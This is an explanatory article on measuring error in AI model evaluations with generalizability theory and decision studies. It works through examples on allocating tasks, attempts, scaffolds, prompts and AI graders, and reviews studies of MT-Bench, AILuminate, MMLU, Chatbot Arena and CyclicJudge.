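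At the UK AI Security Institute, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) built such models for AI evaluations in *HiBayES*. Their software is meant to work with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, because a single agent task can cost hundreds of dollars to solve. It relies on partial pooling, which moves uncertain estimates towards the average of similar ones. In the simplest case, the weight on a task's own results equals their Spearman–Brown reliability. With an intraclass correlation of 0.25, the estimate for a task attempted once puts 25% of the weight on its own result and 75% on the average of all tasks. After ten attempts, the weight on the task's own results rises to 77%.

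Luettgau and colleagues tested four AI models on the 165 tasks of GAIA, with ten attempts per task and several levels of reasoning effort. Most tasks had pass rates of either 0% or 100%. A standard binomial model, in which the AI model, task and settings fully determine the pass probability, fitted this pattern poorly. A beta-binomial model, which draws a pass probability for each combination of AI model, task and settings from a beta distribution around the predicted value, fitted much better. The parameter φ measures how tightly the distribution clusters around that value. The correlation between two attempts at the same combination, beyond what the prediction explains, is 1 / (φ + 1). At φ = 2 and a predicted rate of 50%, the probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the correlation is 1/3, as in Miller's example.

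The beta distribution therefore represents the interactions that the rest of the model leaves out, and estimating them requires repeated attempts at each combination. With only one attempt per combination, the binomial and beta-binomial models assign the same probability to every result, so the data cannot show which model is right.

Luettgau and colleagues present their method's wider intervals as a correction to overconfidence, but their first example doesn't show this. They compare one standard error with a 95% interval, which is about twice as wide by definition. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions correctly. Their method gives a 95% interval of 44% to 49%, and the ordinary formula gives 44% to 50%. With thousands of answers, the choice of method hardly affects the interval for a single domain.

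The prior makes more difference to the estimated variance between domains. The model scored 84% on reasoning questions, so coding and reasoning differ by about 1.8 units of log-odds, a standard deviation of about 1.3. The prior gave only a 5% probability to a standard deviation above 0.2. With just two domains, such a prior pulls the estimate far below 1.3. This does little harm to the accuracy estimates for coding and reasoning, but it would be a serious problem for predicting performance in a third domain.

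Under one of the paper's decision rules, two models are equivalent if the narrower 95% interval lies entirely inside the wider one. This rule also needs care with small samples, because an interval can be wide only because a model made very few attempts. The rule could then treat a weak model as equivalent to a strong one.

### Negative estimates

A variance can't be negative, but analysis of variance sometimes produces a negative estimate because it subtracts one uncertain number from another. In the earlier example of closely matched models, the variance between models is 0.05, the combined interaction and chance variance is 2.00, and there are 20 tasks. The expected mean square is therefore 2.00 + 20 × 0.05 = 3.00 for models and 2.00 for the interaction. With only five models and normally distributed effects, the observed mean square for models would fall below the one for the interaction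 almost four times in ten, giving a negative estimate even though the models do differ.

Evaluators usually set negative estimates to zero before predicting the error of other designs. This makes the estimates too high on average, because it raises the negative ones and leaves the others unchanged. If the task × scaffold variance is set to zero, an evaluator may also wrongly conclude that scaffolds help equally on all tasks, when the test was too small to detect a difference.

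Likelihood methods have a related problem. In Corbeil and Searle's example, analysis of variance estimated the interaction variance at 22.32, but maximum likelihood estimated it at zero. Corbeil and Searle point out that this amounts to removing the interaction from the model, so the method estimates the other components as if there were no interaction. REML kept the interaction, but Lynch and Walsh note that many REML programs can't return negative estimates either, so some bias remains.

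When a variance estimate is negative, it is better to publish the original estimate with an interval than a bare zero. The evaluator can then also calculate the error of a planned design using the upper end of the interval. GENOVA, a program for generalizability studies that NCME's module demonstrates, prints the components both before and after replacing negative values. Stanford AIMS Lab recommends deciding whether to keep a doubtful component by asking whether it changes the conclusion. A component that lowers reliability from 0.9 to 0.6 belongs in the analysis, but one that leaves the ranking of models unchanged may not be worth the extra uncertainty.

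A zero also means little if there is no variation to analyze, as when every attempt at every task fails.

### Facets with few conditions

The precision of a component depends mainly on the number of conditions, and a large number of scores can't compensate for having only a few. Suppose an evaluator tests three scaffolds on so many tasks that each scaffold's average is known exactly. The variance of the three averages is still only an estimate of the variance among all scaffolds, with two degrees of freedom. If scaffold effects are normally distributed, the 95% interval comes from the chi-squared distribution and runs from 2 / 7.38 = 0.27 to 2 / 0.0506 = 39.5 times the estimate. Other numbers of conditions give:

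| Conditions | Degrees of freedom | 95% interval, as a multiple of the estimated variance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.20 to 1,018 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.27 to 39.5 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.36 to 8.3 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.47 to 3.3 |
| 20 | 19 | 0.58 to 2.1 |
| 100 | 99 | 0.77 to 1.3 |

Suppose three scaffolds give an estimated variance of 0.20, as in the running example of one model scored from 0 to 10. The true variance could be anywhere from 0.05 to 7.9, so scaffolds might typically move the model's average by a quarter of a point or by almost three points. The estimate is even less certain with a realistic number of tasks. Gringras's scaffold study also has a wide interval for the scaffold variance.

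Textbook examples can make facets with few levels look more informative than they are. In *Generalizability Theory and Military Performance Measurements*, Shavelson (1991) analyzes invented times for five soldiers loading, unjamming and unloading a revolver at two stations on two occasions, as recorded by four observers. The 240 scores yield 31 components, including 7.40 for occasions and zero for stations, each based on a single degree of freedom. Shavelson says in a footnote that a real study should use large samples. In Corbeil and Searle's data with two columns, the estimated ratio of 21.55 had a standard error of 32. *Example 69.1*, from the manual for the statistics program SAS, attributes the high uncertainty of one component partly to a factor having only two levels, and adds that standard errors from likelihood methods can be unreliable in small samples.

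Interactions are easier to estimate because their degrees of freedom are the product of those of the facets involved. Three scaffolds and 20 tasks provide 2 × 19 = 38 degrees of freedom for the task × scaffold variance. But that calculation assumes that the interactions of different tasks are unrelated. If one scaffold has a web browser and half the tasks require a search, those interactions have the same cause, and the estimate is less precise than 38 degrees of freedom would give.

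One way to handle a facet with few conditions is to pool data from several evaluations. If five laboratories each test a different set of three scaffolds, and the scaffold variance is the same in all five evaluations, they have ten degrees of freedom in total and the interval shrinks to 0.49 to 3.1 times the estimate. If they all test the same three scaffolds, they still have only two degrees of freedom. *AI Cartography* (2026) applies generalizability theory across many benchmarks, and its facets include the models' architecture and the contributors who supplied the models. Pooling on this scale gives more conditions per facet, but the evaluations have to be similar enough for a shared variance to make sense.

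The evaluator can also use a Bayesian model with a stated prior. Suppose again that the averages of three scaffolds have a variance of 0.20, and that the prior for the standard deviation among scaffolds is the positive half of a normal distribution centered on zero. With a scale of 0.5 points for that distribution, the 95% interval for the standard deviation extends up to about 1.0 points, and with a scale of 2 points, it extends to about 2.7. The upper limit comes almost entirely from the prior, so the evaluator should report results under several priors and explain where each prior comes from. Earlier evaluations are a natural source, and Luettgau and colleagues suggest storing the results of each one to use as priors for the next.

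The evaluator can also treat the facet as fixed and limit the claim to the conditions tested. Huebner, Skar and Huang demonstrate this in *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory* with 419 pupils' texts that two raters marked on eight scales. One of their analyses estimates separate variance components for each scale and the correlations between scales. An AI evaluator could do the same for three scaffolds and report how precisely each one measures the models, without estimating the variance among scaffolds in general.

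If the claim has to cover untested scaffolds, the evaluator can report the predicted error as a range. In the running example, a test with one scaffold, one prompt, one grader, 20 tasks and five attempts per task has a standard error of 0.62 points if the scaffold variance is 0.20. Across the interval for that variance, the standard error ranges from 0.48 to 2.8 points. The evaluator would have to test more scaffolds to find out where in that range the true standard error is.

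## Decision studies: choosing what to sample more of

A decision study, or D study, uses variance components estimated from a pilot to predict the error of evaluations that nobody has run yet. These evaluations can have different numbers of tasks, scaffolds or graders than the pilot. The evaluator lists several designs that fit the budget, calculates the standard error of each without collecting new data, and picks one.

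In a decision study, the evaluator divides each variance component by the number of conditions that the average score covers: the task component by the number of tasks, the grader component by the number of graders, and the task × grader component by the number of task–grader pairs.

Brennan, in *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory* (2000), applies the rule to a science test that California gave in 1989–90. Students rotated through five stations, with about 15 minutes at each, and did practical tasks such as finding out which materials conduct electricity. Three raters marked every student's work on every task from 0 to 4. Brennan compares that design with one that has twice as many tasks but only one rater:

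| | Single score | 5 tasks, 3 raters | 10 tasks, 1 rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance between students | 0.298 | 0.298 | 0.298 |
| Student × task | 0.493 | 0.099 | 0.049 |
| Student × rater | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Student × task × rater, with chance | 0.148 | 0.010 | 0.015 |
| Relative error variance | | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Generalizability coefficient, Eρ² | | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Gradings per student | | 15 | 10 |

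The second design is more reliable with a third fewer gradings. Students who did well on one task often did badly on another, while the raters ranked the students almost identically, so adding raters removes little error. Even with unlimited raters, five tasks would give a coefficient of only 0.75. The absolute error leads to the same choice. By Brennan's figures, a 95% interval one point wide requires 12 tasks with one rater (12 gradings) or about 10 tasks with three raters (30 gradings). But more tasks take more of the students' time, and ten would take two and a half hours.

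Brennan attributes the raters' agreement to clear scoring rules and good training, and warns against taking such agreement for granted. In studies from 1912 and 1913, teachers gave widely different grades to the same essays and geometry answers.

### Four ways to spend 200 attempts

An AI evaluation with tasks, attempts, scaffolds, prompts and graders follows the same rule. Suppose an evaluator tests one model with n(t) tasks, n(s) scaffolds, n(p) prompts and n(g) graders, all crossed, and makes n(a) attempts at each combination of task, scaffold and prompt. The total number of attempts is N = n(t) × n(s) × n(p) × n(a), and

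variance of the mean = σ²(t) / n(t) + σ²(s) / n(s) + σ²(p) / n(p) + σ²(g) / n(g)

+ σ²(ts) / [n(t) × n(s)] + σ²(tp) / [n(t) × n(p)] + σ²(tg) / [n(t) × n(g)]

+ σ²(attempt) / N + σ²(attempt × grader) / [N × n(g)]

The formula omits the interactions that are zero in the running example. If they were not zero, the same rule would apply, so an evaluator would divide a scaffold × grader component by n(s) × n(g).

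With the components of the running example, in which one model gets scores from 0 to 10, an evaluator could divide 200 attempts in at least four ways:

- **Design A:** 20 tasks with ten attempts each, using one scaffold, one prompt and one grader.
- **Design B:** 20 tasks, each with two attempts in each of five scaffolds, using one prompt and one grader.
- **Design C:** 20 tasks, each with one attempt in every combination of five scaffolds and two prompts, and four graders who mark every attempt.
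- **Design D:** 200 tasks with one attempt each, using one scaffold, one prompt and one grader.

| Contribution to the variance of the mean | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 0.0275 | 0.0275 | 0.0275 | 0.0028 |
| Scaffold | 0.2000 | 0.0400 | 0.0400 | 0.2000 |
| Prompt | 0.0200 | 0.0200 | 0.0100 | 0.0200 |
| Grader | 0.0800 | 0.0800 | 0.0200 | 0.0800 |
| Task interactions | 0.0225 | 0.0105 | 0.0055 | 0.0023 |
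| Attempt and attempt × grader | 0.0150 | 0.0150 | 0.0135 | 0.0150 |
| Total | 0.365 | 0.193 | 0.117 | 0.320 |
| Standard error (points) | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.57 |

In design A, more than half of the error variance comes from using a single scaffold. Design D has ten times as many tasks but barely improves the standard error, because it doesn't change the scaffold term. Design B uses the same tasks and number of attempts as A, but cuts the scaffold term to a fifth. The single grader then becomes the largest source of error, with 41% of the total. Design C also reduces the grader term, which makes scaffolds the largest source again and tasks the second largest.

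Chance variation between attempts has by far the largest variance component, 2.60 out of 4.30, but it adds only 0.013 to the error variance in each design because every design averages it over 200 attempts. The scaffold component is much smaller, at 0.20, but designs A and D don't average over scaffolds, so all of it remains in their error variance. Evaluators can therefore learn little about what to sample more of from a component's size until they divide it by the number of samples it is averaged over.

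An analyst with only the data from design A would see none of this. Treating the 200 scores as independent gives a standard error of √(4.00 / 200), or 0.14. Clustering by task raises it to √(1.00 / 20 + 3.00 / 200), or 0.25. If the model's average score were 5.0, the 95% interval would be 4.7 to 5.3 under the first analysis and 4.5 to 5.5 under the second. An interval that allows for other scaffolds, prompts and graders would be 3.8 to 6.2.

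Design D is more misleading. Each task has only one attempt, so there are no clusters to correct for, and both analyses give a standard error of 0.14. An evaluator who compared designs by the standard errors estimated from their own data would choose D, although its standard error for the broader claim is larger than that of B or C.

Design C needs 800 gradings, which could be expensive if the graders are people. If each of the four graders instead marks a different quarter of the attempts, spread evenly over tasks, scaffolds and prompts, the total falls to 200 gradings. The standard error stays at 0.34 because the grader component is still averaged over four graders and only the small attempt × grader term grows.

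The evaluator can rotate scaffolds and prompts in the same way. With one attempt at each of 200 tasks, and five scaffolds, two prompts and four graders spread evenly across the tasks, the standard error falls to 0.30. This is the best of these designs for estimating the average, but it is poor for a pilot. Because each task is attempted with only one scaffold, the evaluator can't separate task × scaffold variance from chance.

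### The best number of attempts per task

We have assumed so far that an attempt costs the same in every design and that tasks and scaffolds are free. In practice, someone has to write each new task and check that it is solvable and correctly marked. Suppose the scaffold, prompt and grader are already chosen, each task costs c(task) to create, and each attempt costs c(attempt) to run. With n tasks and m attempts at each, the variance of the mean is [σ²(between) + σ²(within) / m] / n and the total cost is n × [c(task) + m × c(attempt)].

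Doubling the number of tasks halves the variance and doubles the cost, so the product of the two doesn't depend on n. The value of m that minimizes this product is therefore the best one for any budget. Multiplying out the brackets gives

variance × cost = constant + m × σ²(between) × c(attempt) + σ²(within) × c(task) / m

The second term grows with m and the third shrinks. The product of these two terms is the same for every m, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. Setting them equal, and writing σ²(within) / σ²(between) as (1 − ρ) / ρ, gives

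best m = √{[c(task) / c(attempt)] × (1 − ρ) / ρ}

In the running example, ρ is 0.25 for an evaluation with one scaffold, prompt and grader. If a new task costs as much as 12 attempts, the best number of attempts per task is √(12 × 3) = 6. With a budget equal to the cost of 360 attempts, the evaluator could choose among these designs:

| Attempts per task | Tasks | Total attempts | Standard error (points) |
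|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 28 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 26 | 51 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 24 | 72 | 0.29 |
| 6 | 20 | 120 | 0.27 |
| 12 | 15 | 180 | 0.29 |
| 18 | 12 | 216 | 0.31 |

These standard errors leave out the main effects of the scaffold, prompt and grader. Using half or twice the best number of attempts reduces precision by the same small amount. If two designs have the same standard error, the one with more tasks is safer because the evaluator will have more values from which to estimate the between-task variance.

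The formula comes from survey sampling. Pettersson and Sisouphanthong, in *Cost model for an income and expenditure survey*, credit it to Kish's 1965 book. They apply it to a household survey in Laos, where villages correspond to tasks and households to attempts. In urban areas, adding a village cost about $95 and adding a household $24. With a correlation of 0.10 within villages, the best number of households per village would have been 6. The survey used 15, mainly because the households kept diaries and two interviewers stayed in each village for a month to help them. An optimal design would have reached the same precision for 82% of the fieldwork cost, or for 61% if the correlation had been 0.25.

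Correlations in household surveys are often below 0.1 and seldom above 0.3. They tend to be higher in AI evaluations, which favors fewer attempts per task. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems, under two prompts. On average, a model got the same result in all five runs on 80% of the problems, and the median correlation was 0.74. Compared with a single run, unlimited repetition would have narrowed the median model's confidence interval by only 14%.

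With these components, the best number of runs per problem is about 0.53 × √[c(task) / c(attempt)]. Five runs would be optimal only if a new problem cost as much as 88 runs. Zhou and colleagues conclude that repetition becomes worthwhile when a problem costs more than about 3.5 runs, because the formula then gives a number above one. But the number of runs must be whole, and by the same algebra, two runs per problem beat one only when a problem costs more than about seven runs.

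They still recommend two or three runs per problem in a pilot, to measure chance variance. They ran their models at a low temperature, 0.3. At higher temperatures outputs vary more, so the correlation would probably fall and repeated runs would help more.

If a large set of tasks already exists, adding another task to the evaluation takes almost no extra work, so the evaluator should run the model once on as many different tasks as the budget allows. Once the model has attempted every available task, repeating them becomes useful for improving precision.

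If a claim covers other scaffolds, the number of attempts per task matters less than it appears to in the table, because the hidden main effects of the scaffold, prompt and grader add 0.30 to the variance in every row. The standard error is then 0.61 instead of 0.27 with six attempts at each of 20 tasks, and 0.67 with one attempt at each of 28 tasks. Splitting the six attempts at each task evenly between two scaffolds lowers the standard error from 0.61 to 0.52, and the only extra work is setting up the second scaffold.

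### What changes when a facet is fixed

If the tested scaffolds are the only ones of interest, their main effect is no longer an error. In general, a component leaves the error if every facet in it is fixed, and stays if at least one is random. The task × scaffold component therefore stays when only the scaffolds are fixed, since a new set of tasks would suit those scaffolds better or worse. The four designs then have these standard errors:

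| Design | All facets random | Scaffolds fixed | Scaffolds, prompts and graders fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 20 tasks × 10 attempts | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| B: 20 tasks × 5 scaffolds × 2 attempts | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| C: 20 tasks × 5 scaffolds × 2 prompts, 4 graders | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| D: 200 tasks × 1 attempt | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.14 |

Design D moves from third place to second and then to first. When every facet except tasks and attempts is fixed, more tasks and attempts can reduce all the remaining error. An analyst who clustered the data by task would get the same figures of 0.25 for A and 0.14 for D. That analysis is correct if the claim covers only the tested scaffold, prompt and grader.

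With fixed scaffolds, however, the designs no longer estimate the same quantity. B and C estimate the model's average performance over five particular scaffolds, while A and D estimate its performance with one. A company that will ship the model in a single scaffold would waste four-fifths of its attempts under B or C, so it should use design D with its own scaffold and prompt.

That company probably still wants its claim to hold for other competent graders. With the scaffold and prompt fixed and a single random grader, the standard error of design D is 0.32. Splitting the 200 attempts among four graders, 50 each, lowers it to 0.20 without any extra grading.

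Tasks can also be treated as fixed if the claim is only about the score on a particular benchmark. Zhou and colleagues pooled all of a model's runs as if they were independent and calculated the resulting interval. It was about half the correct width for a claim about new problems, and about twice the correct width for a claim about the 99 problems in the test.

When the tasks are fixed, repeated attempts can also show how much the runs of a task vary. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 880 coding tasks and five planned runs of each, where the goal is to estimate the average over all 4,400 runs from only 1,100. If the five runs of a task always agree, one run per task gives the exact average, but an evaluator with only one run per task can't know that they agree. Cheng and colleagues therefore run every task once and a random 220 of them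 a second time. If few of those pairs disagree, they can report a much narrower interval for the average.

In a test that sampled from recorded results on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, the method gave narrower intervals on average than choosing the 1,100 runs at random from the full grid for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 31%. The confidence guarantee doesn't assume that runs are independent, because it relies only on the random choice of which runs to make. It covers only the planned runs of those tasks, not new tasks.

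How much of a benchmark an evaluator needs to run also depends on the decision. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) replayed public agent results to see when a subset of tasks leads to the same comparisons between agents as the full benchmark. When the question was which agent scored higher, 15% of the tasks were enough on AppWorld, 25% on tau-bench and 90% on SWE-bench Verified. On SWE-bench Lite, even 95% of the tasks left 27% of the comparisons unresolved, above the 25% limit. When the question was whether the difference exceeded ten points, 35% of the SWE-bench Lite tasks were enough. These replays treat the full benchmark's results as correct, but the full benchmark is itself a sample of possible tasks, so a subset that gives the same results also carries over any chance error from how the developers chose the tasks.

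### When the components are wrong

A pilot study gives only rough estimates of the variance components. Errors in these estimates usually affect the choice of design less than they affect the design's predicted standard error.

Suppose the true correlation within tasks is 0.25 but is estimated at 0.10 from a pilot. If a new task costs as much as 12 attempts, the formula gives ten attempts per task instead of six. The budget of 360 then covers about 16 tasks, and the true standard error is 0.28, only 3% above the best possible. But the evaluator expected 0.22, so an evaluation planned to be just precise enough would fall well short of the required precision. Errors of this size in the estimated correlation are realistic. When Zhou and colleagues estimated the correlation from two or three runs on half of their problems and compared it with the value on the other half, the average difference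 was about 0.1. Most of that difference came from the choice of problems, so more runs would have helped little.

The same is true of scaffolds. In the earlier example, the scaffold variance estimated from three scaffolds was 0.20, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 7.9. Design B, with five scaffolds and 20 tasks, has a smaller standard error than design D, with one scaffold and 200 tasks, whenever the scaffold variance is above about 0.04. The whole interval lies above that value, so even this very uncertain pilot is enough to prefer B. But B's standard error could still be anywhere from 0.40 to 1.3 points.

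An estimate of zero is more dangerous. If a small pilot finds no scaffold variance, the formula will lead to a design with only one scaffold, and the main evaluation will then contain no data that could show the estimate was wrong. Keeping at least two scaffolds guards against this with little loss of precision, since the number of attempts can stay the same.

Candel and van Breukelen (2026), in *Efficient design of partially nested randomized trials*, offer a more formal safeguard. They study clinical trials that compare group therapy with individual treatment, and derive the same square-root formula for the best therapy group size. Because the correlation isn't known in advance, they specify a plausible range, find each design's worst case within it, and choose the design whose worst case is best, which they call a maximin design.

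For an evaluation with a total score variance of 4.00 and a correlation somewhere between 0.10 and 0.50, the worst case is 0.50, because more strongly correlated scores contain less information. For that case, the formula gives three or four attempts per task. With three attempts at each of 24 tasks, the standard error can't exceed 0.33 points for any correlation in the range. However, this design is less precise than it could be if the correlation is low. At 0.10, its standard error would be 0.26, compared with 0.22 for the best design for that correlation. Candel and van Breukelen acknowledge that planning for an unlikely worst case can require a large budget.

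### Sizing benchmarks that a model grades

When AI models grade the answers, each grading costs money, so the total cost depends on the number of tasks times the number of graders. Li (2024), in *New roles of Lagrange multiplier method in generalizability theory*, solves a problem of this form for students who rate their college teachers on a questionnaire. If every rating costs the same, the best ratio of students to questions equals the ratio of their variance components. At that ratio, students and questions contribute equally to the error. If one contributed more, the evaluator could reduce the total error at the same cost by sampling more of it and less of the other.

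Li's rule closely reproduces the best designs that Anand reports for MT-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended questions. The interaction between system and question had a variance of 0.286, and the reported ceiling on reliability implies a variance of about 0.029 for the interaction between system and grader, so the rule gives about ten times as many questions as graders. Anand's search found that the best design had 30 questions and 4 graders for 120 gradings per system, 60 questions and 6 graders for 360, and 108 questions and 10 graders for 1,080. Having each grader grade each answer once was always better than having the same grader grade it repeatedly.

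Using all 120 gradings on one grader and 120 questions would make the error variance about 1.7 times as large. Anand's budget counts only gradings, but each additional question also requires an answer from each system. Including those answers in the budget would shift the best design further towards fewer questions and more graders.

When a single grader's reliability is near its ceiling, matching the gain from adding graders takes many extra questions. With MT-Bench's own marking instructions, two graders and 30 questions gave a reliability of 0.75, which a single grader would need 77 questions to match. A reliability of 0.78 took three graders with 30 questions, or one grader with 209. No number of questions could bring a single grader to 0.80, because the ceiling for one grader was 0.798.

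The D-study rule predicts that averaging k graders divides the system × grader variance by k. To test this, Anand combined the graders at random into groups of two or three, treated each group's average as a single grader, and estimated the variance again. The new estimates were between 0.93 and 1.11 times the predicted values, with a median of 1.01. The rule still requires the graders to resemble random draws from the universe of graders the claim covers. In a separate test with five open-weight models, graders from different model families disagreed about twice as much as graders from the same family, so a panel from one developer would make the disagreement look too small.

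Changing the grading instructions had a larger effect than adding graders. Anand first used a general scale from 0 to 5, then MT-Bench's template, which uses a scale from 1 to 10 and supplies reference answers for questions on mathematics, reasoning and coding. On the same questions, the number of graders needed for a reliability of 0.80 in a 30-question test fell from 18 to 3. A D study based on the variance components from the first instructions could not have predicted this, because new instructions change the components.

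Asking graders which of two answers was better, instead of asking for a score, nearly eliminated the disagreement. The ceiling for a single grader rose to 0.986, although that estimate comes from only 11 systems and its interval extends down to 0.93. The comparison added answer order as a facet, and a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Presenting every pair in both orders cancels the average effect but doubles the number of gradings.

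Anand also compared the precision of these benchmarks with the improvements published on them. With one grader and MT-Bench's full set of 80 questions, the smallest significant difference between two systems was 0.54 points on a 0-to-5 scale. All 17 published MT-Bench improvements that Anand collected were smaller, with a median of 0.17. For pairwise comparisons with 500 to 805 questions, the threshold was about 10 percentage points, and 37 of 53 published improvements were below it.

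The improvements may still be real. The MT-Bench threshold comes from the general scale, which is less precise than the benchmark's own template. The threshold is also an average over pairs of quite different systems. Many papers instead compare a model with a modified version of itself, and the error is probably smaller for such similar pairs.

A larger design makes a result more repeatable, but it can't remove an error that all the graders share. On SummEval, a set of article summaries rated by human experts, Anand expanded the design from 10 articles and one AI grader to 50 articles and nine graders. The reliability of the system ranking rose from 0.71 to 0.96, but its rank correlation with the experts' ranking rose only from 0.60 to 0.71, and the AI graders became no better at identifying the experts' top three systems.

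## What studies of tasks, prompts and graders have found

In the running example, adding scaffolds and graders reduced error because their assumed variance components were large. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 have estimated variance components for real evaluations. The largest source of error was graders in some studies, tasks in others, and question format in one.

### Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark

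Messing combines a G study and a D study under the name "total evaluation error" and applies this method to several evaluations. Each analysis covers either a model's answers to a set of questions or the grading of existing answers.

Messing studied the grading of AILuminate, a safety benchmark published by MLCommons, a consortium with which Messing is affiliated. Three AI graders judged 141 answers to hazardous requests as safe or unsafe, under five wordings of the grading instructions and three temperatures, with eight repeats of each combination. The 50,760 gradings cost about $12. The answers stayed the same, so the data contain no variation between attempts by the tested model.

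The graders called 94% of the answers safe and agreed about most of them. The task × grader interaction accounted for 43.9% of the variance in single gradings, more than any other component, because the graders disagreed about which answers were unsafe. Prompt wording and temperature each accounted for less than 5%.

The shares are different, however, for the score the benchmark reports, which is an average over 141 tasks. Graders' general leniency accounts for 43.8% of the variance of that average, the task × grader interaction for 16.7%, and prompt wording for under 0.5%. Averaging divides the interaction variance by 141 but does not reduce the leniency variance, so leniency has the larger share even though its variance before averaging is only about 2% of the interaction variance.

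Messing's D study compares the usual design, with one grader and one wording, to a design with three of each. The larger design cuts the standard error by 49% but costs nine times as much, or about 30 cents instead of 3 at the study's prices. Running the full set of wordings, graders and repeats would cost 120 times as much as the usual design and reduce the error by only another 3%.

Cutting the standard error by 49% cuts the variance by 74%. Tripling the number of graders can remove at most 67% of the variance, so the extra prompt wordings must also help, even though wording by itself has little effect on the average. The larger design averages the prompt × grader interaction over nine combinations of grader and wording.

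Messing points out that the small prompt component is a lower limit. An AI model wrote the wordings as paraphrases with the same meaning, and people writing instructions independently would probably differ more. In a check with three frontier models as graders, the task × grader share was 60.6%, compared with 23.8% for the original panel, so the grader component probably wasn't just a result of mixing strong and weak models on that panel.

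### Tasks dominate on MMLU

MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, so a program can mark it without a grader. Messing gave 200 of its questions to three models. Differences between questions on the same subject made up 43% of the variance in single answers, the question × model interaction 21% and chance 20%. Tasks also dominated the variance of the average score, while prompts explained 2.7%.

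That last figure depends heavily on which prompts are included. Messing left out a fifth wording that would have raised the prompts' share to 70%. With so few wordings, a single unusual one can make prompts the largest source of error instead of the smallest, and an evaluator has to decide whether anyone would use that wording.

Messing also simulated three ways to use a fixed budget of calls on these questions. The first ran each question three times with one prompt, and the second ran each question once with one prompt. The third followed the D study, adding questions until all 200 were in the test and then adding prompt wordings. At the larger budgets, the third strategy's typical error was half that of the other two.

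The D study is useful mainly once the test includes all 200 questions. Before that, it leads to much the same design as running each question once. When all 200 are included and the target is accuracy on those questions, differences between them no longer cause error. The only remaining sources of error are the prompt and chance, so a component that was negligible before becomes worth reducing.

### Why more data makes the usual interval worse

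On the website Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site's ranking comes with confidence intervals that account for the sampling of votes. In Messing's analysis of Arena data, the share of the usual 95% intervals that contain the true value falls to 78% as the amount of data grows.

To see why, suppose the true variance of a score from n comparisons is

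a + b / n

Here b / n is the sampling error, which shrinks with more comparisons, and a is the error from choices that affect every comparison, such as the prompt or the grader. The usual interval includes only b / n. More data therefore shrinks the reported error faster than the true error, and the interval becomes too narrow while the estimate hardly improves.

If the errors are normal, coverage of 78% means that a is about 1.6 times b / n. With a tenth of the data, an interval computed the same way would have covered the true value 93% of the time, and the problem would have gone unnoticed. Coverage would have been 67% with twice the data and 37% with ten times as much.

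The same pattern was more extreme in Messing's simulations of a grading pipeline. When the interval allowed only for the choice of tasks, coverage fell from 42% to 7% as the number of tasks grew. Using three prompts and including their variance held coverage at about 55%, and adding three graders raised it to about 85%.

Developers can also exploit variance that the interval leaves out. In another of Messing's simulations, a developer who submitted ten variants and reported only the best gained 0.26 points on a five-point scale. Averaging over several prompts and graders reduced this advantage by up to 46%.

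### Fixed graders treated as a sample

Messing's statistical model treats graders as fixed, but the D study inconsistently divides the grader variance by the number of graders, as if each grader were a new random draw. If three particular graders are the only ones of interest and all mark every answer, their differences in leniency add no error to the panel's average.

Because of this mismatch, Messing's 95% intervals contain a fixed panel's average 99% to 100% of the time. Messing attributes this to the target being a finite panel, while the intervals also allow for graders outside it. Coverage of 99% means that the assumed variance is about 1.7 times the true variance.

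An interval that is too wide is a safer mistake than one that is too narrow, and a claim that has to hold for other graders needs the wider interval. For such a claim, it would be more consistent to treat the graders as random. But the 43.8% estimate for leniency is then very uncertain, because it comes from three graders and has only two degrees of freedom. If the panel is treated as fixed instead, leniency contributes nothing, and the main reason for adding graders no longer applies.

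### Five models that grade one another

Between those two cases lies an evaluation that uses some of the graders on a fixed panel. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, derive the error for this case. If σ²(grader) is the variance of the graders' offsets from the average of a panel of P graders, choosing K of them at random adds

[σ²(grader) / K] × (P − K) / (P − 1)

to the variance of the mean. With one grader, the second factor is 1 and the whole grader variance counts. With the full panel, it is zero.

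Zhu and colleagues had five models answer the 80 questions of MT-Bench ten times each, and the same five models graded every answer from 1 to 10. These are the components for single scores:

| Model being graded | Task | Attempt | Grader | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.53 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 1.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 1.13 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
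| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.83 |

Attempts vary less for the stronger models. The two zeros replace negative estimates and mean the variation was too small to detect.

The grader component is never the largest in the table, but it accounts for more than 94% of the variance of a model's average score when one grader marks one attempt at each question. For GPT-5.2, the standard error is 0.60 points with one randomly chosen grader and would be 0.13 without the grader component. The panel's average scores for the top three models were within 0.14 points of each other (8.75, 8.72 and 8.61).

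Based on the average marks in the paper, about three-fifths of the grader component is leniency towards all five models alike, which cancels when one grader marks all the models. The other two-fifths is the model × grader interaction, which can change a ranking. Four of the graders scored Gemini 3 Flash 0.11 to 0.19 points above GPT-5.2, while GPT-5.2 scored itself 0.47 points above Gemini 3 Flash. Qwen ranked last in the panel's grading but tied for first in its own.

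As a remedy, the paper proposes rotating the graders so that each marks an equal share of the answers and their offsets cancel. This takes no more grading than using a single grader. With one attempt at each of the 80 questions and each grader marking 16 of them, the standard error for GPT-5.2 falls from 0.60 to 0.13. The 0.13 figure applies to the average of these five graders. If they are treated as a sample from a larger population, the standard error is about 0.32, roughly half that of a single grader.

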